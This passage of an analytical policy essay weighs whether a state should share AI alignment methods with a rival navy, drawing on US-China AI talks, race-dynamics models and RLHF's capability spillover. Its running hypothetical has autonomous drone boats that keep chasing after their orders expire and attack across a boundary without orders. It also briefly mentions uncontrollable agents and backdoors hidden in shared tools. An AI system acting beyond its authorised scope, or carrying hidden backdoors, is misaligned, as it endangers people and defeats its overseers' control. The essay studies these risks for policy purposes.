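RAND also argues that limited talks now could make closer cooperation possible later, because experts who already know each other will find it easier to work together if a failing military system causes a crisis. Its evidence is the history of permissive action links, or nuclear locks. Earlier contact between American and Soviet experts helped the two countries cooperate on the locks, while a lack of contact hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan. Pakistan is weaker evidence than it seems, because more meetings would have changed little if American fears about its readiness levels decided the matter. Friendships among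 civilian AI researchers also might not help much in a naval crisis, when officers are the ones who need to believe each other.

RAND concedes that even nontechnical exchanges can have a "seatbelt-and-brakes effect", its term for risk compensation. If state A persuades state B to retest its boats after every update, B's admirals may trust the boats more and deploy more of them. The objection that reliability is military power therefore applies to good advice as well as to a power-cutting circuit. RAND claims only that advice is less likely to leak the most sensitive technical details.

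Testing is the hardest part of the exchange to keep separate from technique. RAND warns that a test of how well an AI system can help with cyber attacks could also be used to train it to carry them out. Something similar could happen with the boats. Suppose A advises B to check what a boat does when its order expires mid-chase. B runs the test, finds that its boats keep going, and retrains them. A has told B which fault to look for and so helped make B's fleet more dependable, without revealing a training method.

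A supporter of limited exchange can accept that result, because B's engineers could have thought of the test themselves. The simulated encounters A uses are more sensitive, so a workable rule would have A describe the kinds of tests it runs but keep the encounters secret.

### The accidents would still happen

One objection is that a limited exchange leaves the dangerous systems unchanged. B's boats will keep ignoring time limits unless B finds and fixes the fault, no matter how often the two sides compare frameworks.

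Even so, a warning can make war less likely. In the inequality used earlier to weigh sharing, an alignment technique reduces *λ*, the number of unordered attacks A expects each year. A warning does not change *λ*, but it reduces *m*, the chance that an attack starts a war. With the invented figures used there, the chance of accidental war is about 2 percent over two years. If prompt and believable messages halve *m*, that chance falls to about 1 percent. Sharing a technique gives the same reduction, but it also makes B's boats more useful in a war.

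The warning doesn't reduce the direct damage, since A still loses the patrol boat. It also works only if A believes it, so halving *m* may be optimistic. But the channel would stay useful after B had found its own fix, and it would cover accidents caused by A's boats, which the inequality leaves out.

The objection defeats the claim that a limited exchange makes weapons safer, but it is much weaker against the claim that an exchange makes war less likely. Even McGuire, who opposes technical help, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks of advanced AI and build some confidence between them. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology calls a conversation about risk "the low-hanging fruit". He suggests that each country explain how it sees the dangers and what it can do about them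 within its own system.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. McGuire distrusts Beijing's motives partly because of this meeting.

That November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the White House statement, quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, both leaders also saw a need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". An official Chinese summary of the meeting gave a similar account. The affirmation was the first step of its kind between the two countries, and it was unclear at the time whether more would follow.

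AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Lawder reported that the two governments were by then discussing guardrails for the most powerful models.

Trade negotiators reached the resulting agreement in September. According to China's commerce ministry, as reported in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, the two countries' economic teams met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. They agreed that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks, would also establish a dialogue on AI, and the two men had already held its first session. When Xi's state visit ended on 25 September, the White House announced the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, and Beijing confirmed both the next day.

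Neither Bessent nor He commands any armed forces, and the topics Bessent has mentioned are mostly dangers that both governments face from elsewhere. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent said future talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. This agenda would easily include a rogue civilian agent but might not include a drone boat belonging to the other side's navy.

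Trump had modest expectations for the September summit. He wrote beforehand that he wanted to leave super intelligence, his preferred term for AI, "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said at the White House that AI development must always be under human control.

Bessent came closest to endorsing a limited exchange in a speech in New York on 10 November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practice for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings between the two countries' systems. This is close to what RAND had proposed, although his reference to testing models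 "before their release" suggests he was thinking of commercial ones.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The next day Trump told reporters they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. He did not say what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the same day that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions.

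Both governments had promised another round of the AI dialogue for November. Neither China's official report of the Shenzhen meeting nor press reports of what Trump and Bessent said afterwards mention one, so it is unclear whether the round took place. Trump and Xi may meet again in December, when the United States hosts the G20 in Miami.

### What Beijing has confirmed

The September announcements differ mainly in vocabulary. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House text refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", whereas the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to adopt the American term. Zhao (2026) reported for Chinese state television, in *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问*, that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said only that China took the American position seriously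 and respected the wording. Xinhua, the official news agency, kept using "AI" in *Urgent* (2026).

The term could cause problems if the two sides mean different things by it. Many researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, and a fault in a drone boat would not be an SI incident under that definition. Neither text defines "incident". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

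The American and Chinese accounts of Shenzhen differ more. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent calls the military understanding one of the trip's major achievements. The official Chinese report, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says the two countries should work together to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, but does not mention military use. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks contains the understanding either.

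Xi's call for human control is consistent with Bessent's account but does not confirm it, because Xi had used almost the same words in September, before anyone had announced an understanding about military decisions. Beijing has therefore endorsed the November 2024 statement on the military use of AI, but the evidence for the broader understanding comes from American accounts.

Those accounts also leave it unclear what the presidents agreed. Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that no major operation should be "launched without a human being involved". The first version is far stricter than the others, because requiring a person to take part in every decision would bar both countries from using autonomous weapons, which the American directive allows. Washington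 has not announced that it is giving them up, so Bessent more likely meant the narrower versions.

The narrower versions would do little about the drones in the strait, because B could honour the understanding in full and still have the drone that worries A most. An officer ordered the straying boat's patrol, so a human was involved when it began. No person launched the chase across the boundary, but nobody would call that chase a major operation.

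TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments have not said which operations count as major, how much human participation is enough, or how anyone would monitor compliance. The amount of participation may be the hardest to settle, because an officer who approves every target the software proposes is involved in the decision but may not control it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions belong to people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

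Liao also said there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or worsen a war. Developing more together would suit a limited exchange, because two navies don't have to describe how their drones work to discuss what would happen if one crossed a boundary.

### China's terms

Chinese officials present the dialogue as a small part of how the world should govern AI. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called it an "important pathway" in September and said that the United Nations should have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak. His colleague Mao Ning, asked on 16 November about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries, said that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines in it or form closed, exclusive circles, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026).

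If AI belongs to everyone, it is hard to discuss safety without discussing who may buy the hardware. American officials and analysts mostly want to keep the two subjects separate, but Beijing keeps connecting them. On the day Mao spoke, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. He Weiwen, a Chinese trade expert, told the state-run newspaper that Washington needed to address the "negative factors" it had introduced.

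This stems from a suspicion that safety talks are a way to keep China in second place. Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, says in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that Washington seems to want the two countries to manage the risks jointly while it keeps its technological advantage. This is a fair description of American policy. When Bessent announced the military understanding in an interview, he also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

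China's policy on nuclear weapons shows how such a suspicion can work. Trump has sought a treaty with Russia and China to reduce nuclear arsenals since his first term, and China has always refused, saying that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs and America's. This counts against McGuire's expectation that a wider American lead in AI would make Beijing more willing to accept limits, since Beijing's stated reason for refusing nuclear limits is that it is behind. The stated reason may not be the real one, and AI may turn out differently. But China agreed to an incident channel while it was behind in AI, which suggests that it objects less to exchanging warnings than to accepting limits, and this supports the middle position.

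The Chinese leadership's statements about human control are also hard to reconcile with its military's aims. Liao told VOA that the People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to speed up its decisions and act before its adversaries can. The Pentagon wants much the same. Both militaries are therefore reducing the time a person would have to intervene, while their governments say a person should always be involved.

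### Russia

The dialogue and the incident channel are both between Washington and Beijing and do not include Russia. Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, where the three leaders declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin acknowledged that the declaration had no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply.

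The declaration by Trump, Xi and Putin does not seem to have covered AI. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, summarizes it as covering United Nations reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of officials from international courts and the vow about nuclear war. Trump treats AI as a contest with only two leading players, yet Russia has already tried ground robots in Syria and is fighting a war in which drones cause a large share of the deaths. If a Russian drone strayed into the waters of a NATO country, the new channel would not reach Moscow.

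## Whether a rival with more reliable AI becomes safer or bolder

Suppose B runs 100 drones in the strait, and each has a 2 percent chance per year of attacking without orders. A should expect two such attacks a year. A then gives B a technique that cuts the chance to 0.5 percent per drone. If B's fleet stays the same size, A should expect one attack every two years. But B may trust its drones more and buy more of them.

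| B's fleet after sharing | Unordered attacks A should expect each year | Extra drones A would face in a war |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 200 | 1 | 100 |
| 400 | 2 | 300 |
| 500 | 2.5 | 400 |

A has fewer accidents to fear as long as B has fewer than 400 drones. If B expands its fleet from 100 drones to 200, accidents halve, but in a war A would face twice as many drones, each more reliable than before.

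In general, accidents fall as long as the fleet grows by a smaller factor than the accident rate shrinks. Let *N*₀ and *N*₁ be the size of the fleet before and after sharing, and *p*₀ and *p*₁ the yearly chance that a drone attacks without orders. Accidents fall if

*N*₁/*N*₀ < *p*₀/*p*₁

A larger fleet stands here for any increase in use. If B keeps 100 drones but sends each on four times as many missions, it will have as many accidents as it did before the fourfold improvement in reliability. Where B sends the drones also matters. If it doubles its fleet and moves it close to A's ports, where each accident is twice as dangerous, the total danger also returns to its earlier level.

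A also has to count its lost military advantage. Let *H* be the harm A expects from one unordered attack, including the chance that it starts a war. Let *M* be everything A loses because B's drones would be more numerous and more dependable in a war. Sharing makes A safer if

(*N*₀*p*₀ − *N*₁*p*₁)*H* > *M*

Take the fleet of 200, and suppose again that one unordered attack in twenty leads to war. Cutting the attacks from two a year to one lowers the yearly chance of an accidental war from about 10 percent to about 5 percent. Suppose there is also a 10 percent chance each year that B starts a war on purpose. A's gain disappears if the larger fleet either raises that chance to 15 percent or leaves it unchanged but makes any war a third more harmful to A.

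### Why B might use more drones

One way to estimate the fleet's growth is to calculate how much the technique lowers the cost of each drone. Suppose a drone costs B $1 million a year to buy, crew and maintain, and an unordered attack does B $7 million of damage. If each drone has a 2 percent chance of such an attack each year, accidents add $140,000 to its yearly cost. A's technique lowers this to $35,000, so the total cost falls by about 9 percent. B would probably buy a few more drones at the lower price, but buying four times as many would be surprising.

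This suggests that risk compensation is usually too weak to cancel the benefit of a large safety improvement. But the reasoning fails if B's admirals refuse to use a weapon until it is reliable enough. B could then respond to a modest improvement by sending a whole fleet to sea at once, as with the 80 boats it kept in port in the earlier example.

### Rivals that can hold back

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models this kind of jump. Two states compete to be the first to gain a decisive advantage from a new technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. The powerful version gives it a better chance of winning but carries a greater risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides. A state that waits may learn more, and one that reaches the highest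 of three levels of knowledge can deploy without risk.

Winning is worth 0 to a state, a disaster is worth −1, and losing is worth −*e*. Stafford and colleagues call *e* enmity. It lies between 0 and 1 and measures how bad it would be to lose to this rival. Both states would therefore rather lose than have a disaster happen.

In one of their examples, enmity is fairly low (*e* = 0.3) and one state starts ahead. If the most powerful version of the weapon carries a disaster risk below about 17 percent, both states always deploy it. Between 17 and 20 percent, the state that is behind can wait. Above 20 percent, the leader can wait too, and if its rival catches up, both deploy the weaker version. A safety advance that lowers the risk from 21 to 16 percent therefore makes a disaster more likely overall, because both states start using a weapon they would otherwise not have used. A much larger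 advance would help, because once both states are deploying the weapon, every further cut in its risk makes a disaster less likely.

Surprisingly, a safety advance is more likely to reduce the risk when the rival is more hostile. When losing would be worse, states deploy the powerful version even if it is quite dangerous, so there is less restraint for the advance to undo. Stafford and colleagues conclude that small safety advances are the most likely to backfire, and that it is sometimes better to wait to share research until it can reduce the danger substantially. They also suggest working on the safety of a less powerful version, so that states choose it over the riskier one. For A, this might mean helping B with patrol boats that stay inside a boundary, but not with a swarm that plans its own attacks.

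The model doesn't include sharing as an option. This advice is inferred from what happens when the technology becomes safer for both states, whereas A's technique would go only to B. The model also assumes that both states choose the safest available equilibrium (a combination of strategies that neither wants to depart from), so real outcomes could be less safe.

The same model bears on whether A should want B to catch up. A state that is behind is most dangerous when it badly wants to avoid losing and its inferior weapon still has a decent chance of winning. It then deploys early and recklessly. Catching up would make it more careful, because it could get the same performance at less risk. If it is too weak to win or does not much mind losing, it waits, and catching up makes things worse. In the model, though, a state catches up by gaining knowledge that improves both safety and power. A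 would be giving up its lead to make B more careful, which goes well beyond sharing an alignment technique.

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) get a similar jump from a simpler model. Developers race for a large prize, and those who skip safety precautions move *s* times as fast but lose everything with probability *p*. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating the best move. When the prize is close enough to dominate all other payoffs, the group does better with everyone safe if *p* exceeds 1 − 1/*s*, but individuals settle on safety only if *p* exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*). If unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 percent and 78 percent. A technique that lowered *p* from 85 percent to 60 percent would thus shift the group to unsafe development, even though everyone would be better off staying safe.

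The kind of safety improvement A provides also matters. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competitors who continually choose how fast to develop a technology while knowledge about safety advances at a steady pace. If the more advanced competitor gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that ends all their profits. When this risk is low, they race. When it is high, there is no longer an equilibrium in which both always race, but there is still one in which they slow down to the pace of safety. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen.

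To use invented numbers, suppose that racing at full speed would raise both competitors' profits by 10 percent a year, and that safety advances at 60 percent of top development speed. Slowing down to match safety would then give up 4 percentage points of growth. If the yearly disaster risk is the same however far they get ahead of safety, they prefer slowing down together to racing together only if that risk is at least 4 percent. Sharing a technique that cuts the risk from 6 percent to 3 percent would therefore make them prefer racing. If the shared technique instead speeds up safety to 80 percent of top speed, the threshold falls to 2 percent, so they would prefer slowing down even at some lower levels of risk.

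The power-cutting circuit is closer to the technique that reduces the risk, because it makes a drone whose software nobody fully understands less dangerous to send out. A faster way to test new software is closer to the technique that speeds up safety. The comparison is loose, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model safety advances equally for both sides and neither can choose to share it. They also have firms in mind, although they think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China.

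One analysis finds that restraint is harder to sustain when competitors can hide their progress for a while. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes a related problem in which firms would stop if their rivals did, but they cannot observe each other well, so each waits for the other to stop first. A state that helps a rival make its military AI more reliable would want to see how many drones the rival builds afterward.

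### Rivals that compete regardless

If B will deploy its drones whatever happens, making safety easier to achieve looks much better for A. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the chance of a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. Enmity again measures how bad it is to lose compared with a disaster.

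"Racing to the Precipice" models teams that compete to build AI first and can go faster by skimping on safety. When teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team gives up just enough safety to stop the runner-up from trying to overtake it. The chance of disaster depends partly on *µ*, which measures how much capability matters, relative to skimping on safety, in deciding who wins. With two teams that each consider the other's victory as bad as a disaster, the chance is 67 percent when *µ* = 1. A technique that halves how much safety slows a team has the same effect as doubling *µ*, and lowers the chance to 42 percent. In this model, reducing that slowdown always makes disaster less likely.

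Armstrong and colleagues reach a more favourable result than Stafford and colleagues because the teams in Armstrong's model cannot choose to stay out of the race. No team is holding back a dangerous system, so a safety technique cannot lead any team to deploy one. Whether B's drones are already at sea therefore matters more than most other details of the models.

Enmity raises the risk in both models. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows that requiring the winner of the race to give part of its prize to causes the losers also value has the same effect as lowering enmity. In the strait, a guarantee that the losing side's ships could still pass might have a similar effect.

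Armstrong and colleagues also find that information can be dangerous. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster falls from 67 to 50 percent if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. This is only a weak reason for caution about sharing evidence that reveals how good A's drones are, because the result depends on how the model represents the race. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites later work in which revealing capabilities usually lowers the risk, except in very competitive races where cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

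In Jensen and colleagues' own model, players buy computing power and divide it between performance, which improves their chance of winning, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. A government or supplier can give general-purpose help by making computing power cheaper for one player or for everyone. Players can then afford more safety, but also more performance, which may make the system harder to keep safe. If safety and performance both grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them, the net effect depends on how fast safety deteriorates as performance improves. Doubling the spending on both raises the odds of avoiding a disaster by about 19 percent if the deterioration is mild, but lowers them by about 29 percent if it is strong.

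Their results for helping a single player are also mixed. A very large subsidy makes a disaster extremely unlikely, because the player who receives it can spend freely on safety without worrying about its competitors. Smaller subsidies can make a disaster more likely. A would hardly want to make B unbeatable, so only the smaller subsidies are relevant. The model doesn't include sharing a safety technique, but it gives A a reason to avoid help that B could easily divert to making its drones faster or better armed.

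### Models in which one side can share

Stafford and Trager (2022) do treat sharing as a choice in *The IAEA Solution*, another draft. The leading state gives its rival some of its discoveries, and in return the rival stops pursuing the most dangerous technology. The paper compares this arrangement with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers help with civilian nuclear technology to states that give up nuclear weapons.

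Such a bargain can work even when the leader could not pay its rival to stay out of the race. Once the leader is far enough ahead, the rival can no longer threaten to rejoin, so the leader has no reason to keep paying. Shared knowledge keeps the rival close enough to make that threat. When a lot depends on winning, the bargain works only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large. Stafford and Trager find that the bargain can survive even if the states cannot monitor each other perfectly.

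They do not model investments in safety, but A could adapt the idea by offering its alignment technique in exchange for a limit on B's fleet. If the limit were 200 drones, A could work out in advance how much B might enlarge its fleet because its drones were more reliable, though B might still use each drone more.

Sharing more can also remove the reason to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. In an illustrative example, three racing companies get through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, whereas a common rule on research spending would stretch it to 69 months. If all three published their capability findings at once, they would slow just as much, because none could get ahead. Two navies that published everything about their drones might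 lose interest in racing too, but they build the drones to gain a military advantage. Gan's result doesn't apply to a navy that shares only its safety methods, because it concerns the sharing of capability findings.

Feaver and Niou's study of new nuclear states, discussed earlier, is in some ways closer to A's decision, because assistance is one of the choices it covers. A would face the risk that its help encourages other states to arm, even if B's drone fleet did not grow.

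### An experiment on falling behind

The models rest on assumptions about how rivals respond to risk and to each other. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested some of these assumptions on people recruited online, who played in pairs as competing technology companies. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had advanced furthest won a prize.

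A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. Participants did not choose unsafe development significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and a separate test of their attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10 percent. It did not differ significantly from the others once they accounted for how each race had gone.

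Reducing the maximum risk by a third did not make people noticeably more reckless, contrary to the first prediction. This is mild evidence against risk compensation, but unsafe play was common in every group, so there may have been little room for it to increase.

The finding in the title came from exploratory analysis after the predictions had failed. If both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, each step a participant was ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26 percent in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and 21 percent in another (p = 0.113). Only the first result is statistically significant by the usual threshold, and barely. The estimate also changes direction for participants who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe opponent, so "falling behind drives unsafe development" is too strong a summary.

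Participants' choices were more clearly linked to their opponent's last move. In a level race, a participant who had just played safe had about 1.8 or 1.9 times the odds of choosing unsafe development if the opponent had just chosen it (p = 0.002 or lower). If states behave similarly, B's willingness to take risks with its drones depends partly on how A uses its own, and A could undermine the help it gives B by deploying recklessly. But the researchers warn against reading the link as causal, because each choice depends on the whole history of the race.

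The experiment is very weak evidence about states in any case. Its participants played for small stakes, knew the exact rules and could see each other's every move. The risk fell only on the player who took it, whereas A is worried about B's accidents because they harm A. Participants could also act without persuading military commanders, passing a budget or waiting for ships to be built.

### Drivers and nuclear forces

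People have studied risk compensation most thoroughly in road safety. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American rules requiring safer cars had not reduced road deaths, because drivers responded by driving more dangerously. Part of his evidence suggested that the rules had saved some people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths. A is in the pedestrian's position, since it bears part of the danger if B's admirals become bolder.

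Later research has mostly been less pessimistic. In a 2003 study of American seat belt laws, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that wearing belts reduced deaths overall, although by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly. Their result suggests that a full offset like the one Peltzman described is far from inevitable.

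Neither study applies directly to drones. A driver gains only a little time by driving faster, while an admiral may gain control of a strait by sending out more boats, so the admiral has more to gain from taking the risk. A seat belt also protects the driver after a crash has started, whereas A's technique prevents the unordered attack. But B can't take on more risk as quickly as a driver can speed up, because its fleet can grow only as fast as its budget and shipyards allow.

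Nuclear history is closer to A's problem, but it does not isolate the effect of safety devices. Stafford and colleagues note that President Eisenhower gave American commanders in Europe authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, although he knew someone down the chain of command might do something foolish. The United States did not yet have permissive action links, which are coded locks on nuclear weapons, and the US Navy later kept missile submarines on patrol for decades without them. The lack of locks did not prevent high readiness in either case.

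The United States put locks on its nuclear weapons in Europe during the 1960s, while the number of those weapons grew to about 7,000. The buildup looks like the boldness that opponents of sharing predict, but Washington also wanted the weapons to make up for the Soviet Union's larger army, and would probably have sent many of them without the locks. The American buildup doesn't show what the Soviet Union did with American advice on locks.

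Armed forces have accepted accidents with ordinary weapons too. According to Stafford and colleagues, more than 15,000 people died in aviation accidents on American soil while the US military was rapidly modernising its aircraft in the Second World War. Under such wartime pressure, better safety would have saved lives without putting many more aircraft into the air. Stafford and colleagues also observe that in 2022 major powers were still holding back from fully autonomous weapons, partly because they feared terrible mistakes. If that fear keeps a navy's drones in port, a safety technique could do much more to increase the number deployed.

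### When sharing lowers A's total risk

A is most likely to benefit if B already uses its drones about as much as it can. This could be because B is short of money, crews or chips, or because it has sent out every drone it has for fear of falling behind. The technique then reduces accidents without leading B to deploy many more drones.

The improvement also has to be large. If A's technique cuts the chance of an unordered attack from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, B cancels the benefit by adding just 34 drones. If it cuts the chance to 0.5 percent, B can triple its fleet and A will still see fewer accidents. A technique that works only a little is worse than either if B's admirals believe it works very well, because B will expand its fleet based on what they believe.

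Even if sharing greatly reduces accidents, A is worse off if *M*, the loss of military advantage, outweighs that benefit. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a safety advance is more likely to prevent disasters when enmity is high, because the rivals have already abandoned restraint. That finding is less reassuring if enmity is high because B wants to take the strait by force, since dependable drones may then do A more harm than accidents would have done.

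Enmity in the model measures only how much a state minds losing, which can be a great deal even if the state does not want to attack. The best rival for A to help is therefore a frightened one that already has all its drones at sea and does not plan to use them first. The worst is one that is preparing an attack and keeps its drones in port because it cannot yet rely on them.

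## Whether alignment methods can be separated from capabilities

Even a frightened rival that already has all its drones at sea could use A's help to build better weapons. How much better depends on the shared methods' capability spillover. The power-cutting circuit has almost none, because it is separate from the software that finds and follows targets. Most alignment methods change that software, so it is harder to share them without also making the rival's drones more capable.

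### Training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known alignment method and a clear case of spillover. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes three steps. Developers first train a model on examples of good answers. People then choose the better answer from each pair the model produces, and developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's preferences. Finally, developers adjust the original model so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

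In the usual version, if one answer scores *d* points more than another, the chance that a person prefers it is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). A lead of one point means a 73 percent chance, and a lead of two points means 88 percent. The last step then maximises

average score − *β* × drift

where drift is how far the model has moved from its starting version and *β* is the penalty for moving. The penalty helps the model keep the skills it already had.

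Suppose B's officers compare mission plans for its drone boats. They mark down plans that send a boat across the boundary, so the planning model learns to stay inside it. They also prefer plans that find the intruder sooner or use fewer boats. A single score combines these preferences, so training makes the model both more obedient and better at planning. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) observes that the same can happen with chat assistants, because people prefer intelligent ones.

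A could advise B to have its officers compare only plans of equal military merit, so that they judge obedience alone. That would reduce the spillover, but A could not enforce it, because B can reward anything it likes once it knows the procedure.

Civilian developers have already reused the procedure in this way. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), they first applied reinforcement learning to language models to align them, and later to teach them mathematics, programming and reasoning. The procedure changed little. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) reports that developers kept the framework of RLHF but replaced the reward model with an automatic check, for example of whether an answer is correct. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) likewise finds that current methods differ mainly in where the reward comes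 from and how developers optimise for it.

One of the best-known results is R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Relax* (2026) traces it back to InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that showed RLHF could work at scale. InstructGPT's successors mostly used an optimisation algorithm called PPO. DeepSeek developed GRPO, which needs less computation, and used it to train R1 with automatic checks on its answers. An alignment method that American researchers had published thus helped a rival build stronger models.

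DeepSeek might have reached the same result without RLHF research, since reinforcement learning is much older than RLHF and PPO was not designed for alignment. Researchers also disagree about how much RLHF advanced capabilities. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post by one of RLHF's developers, argues that RLHF mattered little commercially because simply training models to imitate good answers works nearly as well. A commenter replies that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and guesses that ChatGPT did as much for capabilities research as an extra $10 billion of investment. RLHF could plausibly increase a navy's investment too, because admirals who find a planning model easy to direct may pay for a more powerful one.

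### Four risks of working with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues also cite RLHF as a safety method that can improve performance. They set out four risks for a state that cooperates with a rival on AI safety:

- The research could advance AI in general, including dangerous capabilities.
- It could advance the rival's capabilities in particular, through the results themselves or through the knowledge and resources that the partners share.
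- It could expose sensitive information about other strategic technology. To study how AI might attack a power grid, for example, the partners may need to know how the grid works.
- It could give the rival openings to do harm, such as hiding a backdoor in a shared tool.

The greatest danger for A is that a shared method would improve B's fleet more than its own, because a method that improved both equally would change the military balance less. Sharing methods for weapons also risks exposing more sensitive information than sharing methods for civilian AI, since A's military AI is itself a sensitive technology.

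Bucknall and colleagues use these risks to rate four areas of research.

| Area of research | Advances AI in general | Advances the rival | Exposes sensitive information | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
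| Evaluation | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification is a relatively safe area for cooperation because it confirms claims about a system without improving it, and the partners can limit the checks to properties they already know about. An inspector might still learn how a data centre protects itself, and a rival might fake compliance by building a weakness into the verification tool. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws.

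Shared protocols carry the least risk because they record what all the partners already know and don't require access to anyone else's AI. The main danger is that a state will use the process to promote standards that favour its own companies. Infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. A computing cluster built for safety research can also train a dangerous model, although sharing the cluster makes such use easier to notice. Evaluation is also risky because testers often need to find out how to get the best performance from a model.

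These ratings are preliminary judgements, not measurements. Protocols score well partly because of how Bucknall and colleagues define them. If A tells B only what B already knows, A loses nothing, but B's boats may not improve. None of the four areas consists of methods for making a system more aligned, so A has to judge for itself how the four risks apply to those methods.

### What B would learn from five methods

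The table applies the same risks to five kinds of method that A might share. "Building a stronger system" covers gains in capability, whether for B alone or for other states. "Attacking A's systems" covers exposed information and opportunities for harm. The entries are judgements about A and B, not findings.

| Method | Controlling its own system | Building a stronger system | Attacking A's systems |
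|---|---|---|---|
| Training from feedback | How to make a model follow its officers' preferences | A lot, because B can reward any skill in the same way | Little from the method, more from A's own feedback |
| Training to stay within authorised scope | How to make boats respect limits on time, place and targets | Little | Where and when A's boats hold back |
| Robustness to deception by an enemy | How to keep others from misdirecting its boats | A lot in war, because A can no longer fool them | Which tricks A has prepared for, and which it may have missed |
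| Interpretability | Why a boat strayed, and whether a fix worked | Some, because B can diagnose other faults too | Little without A's model, a lot with it |
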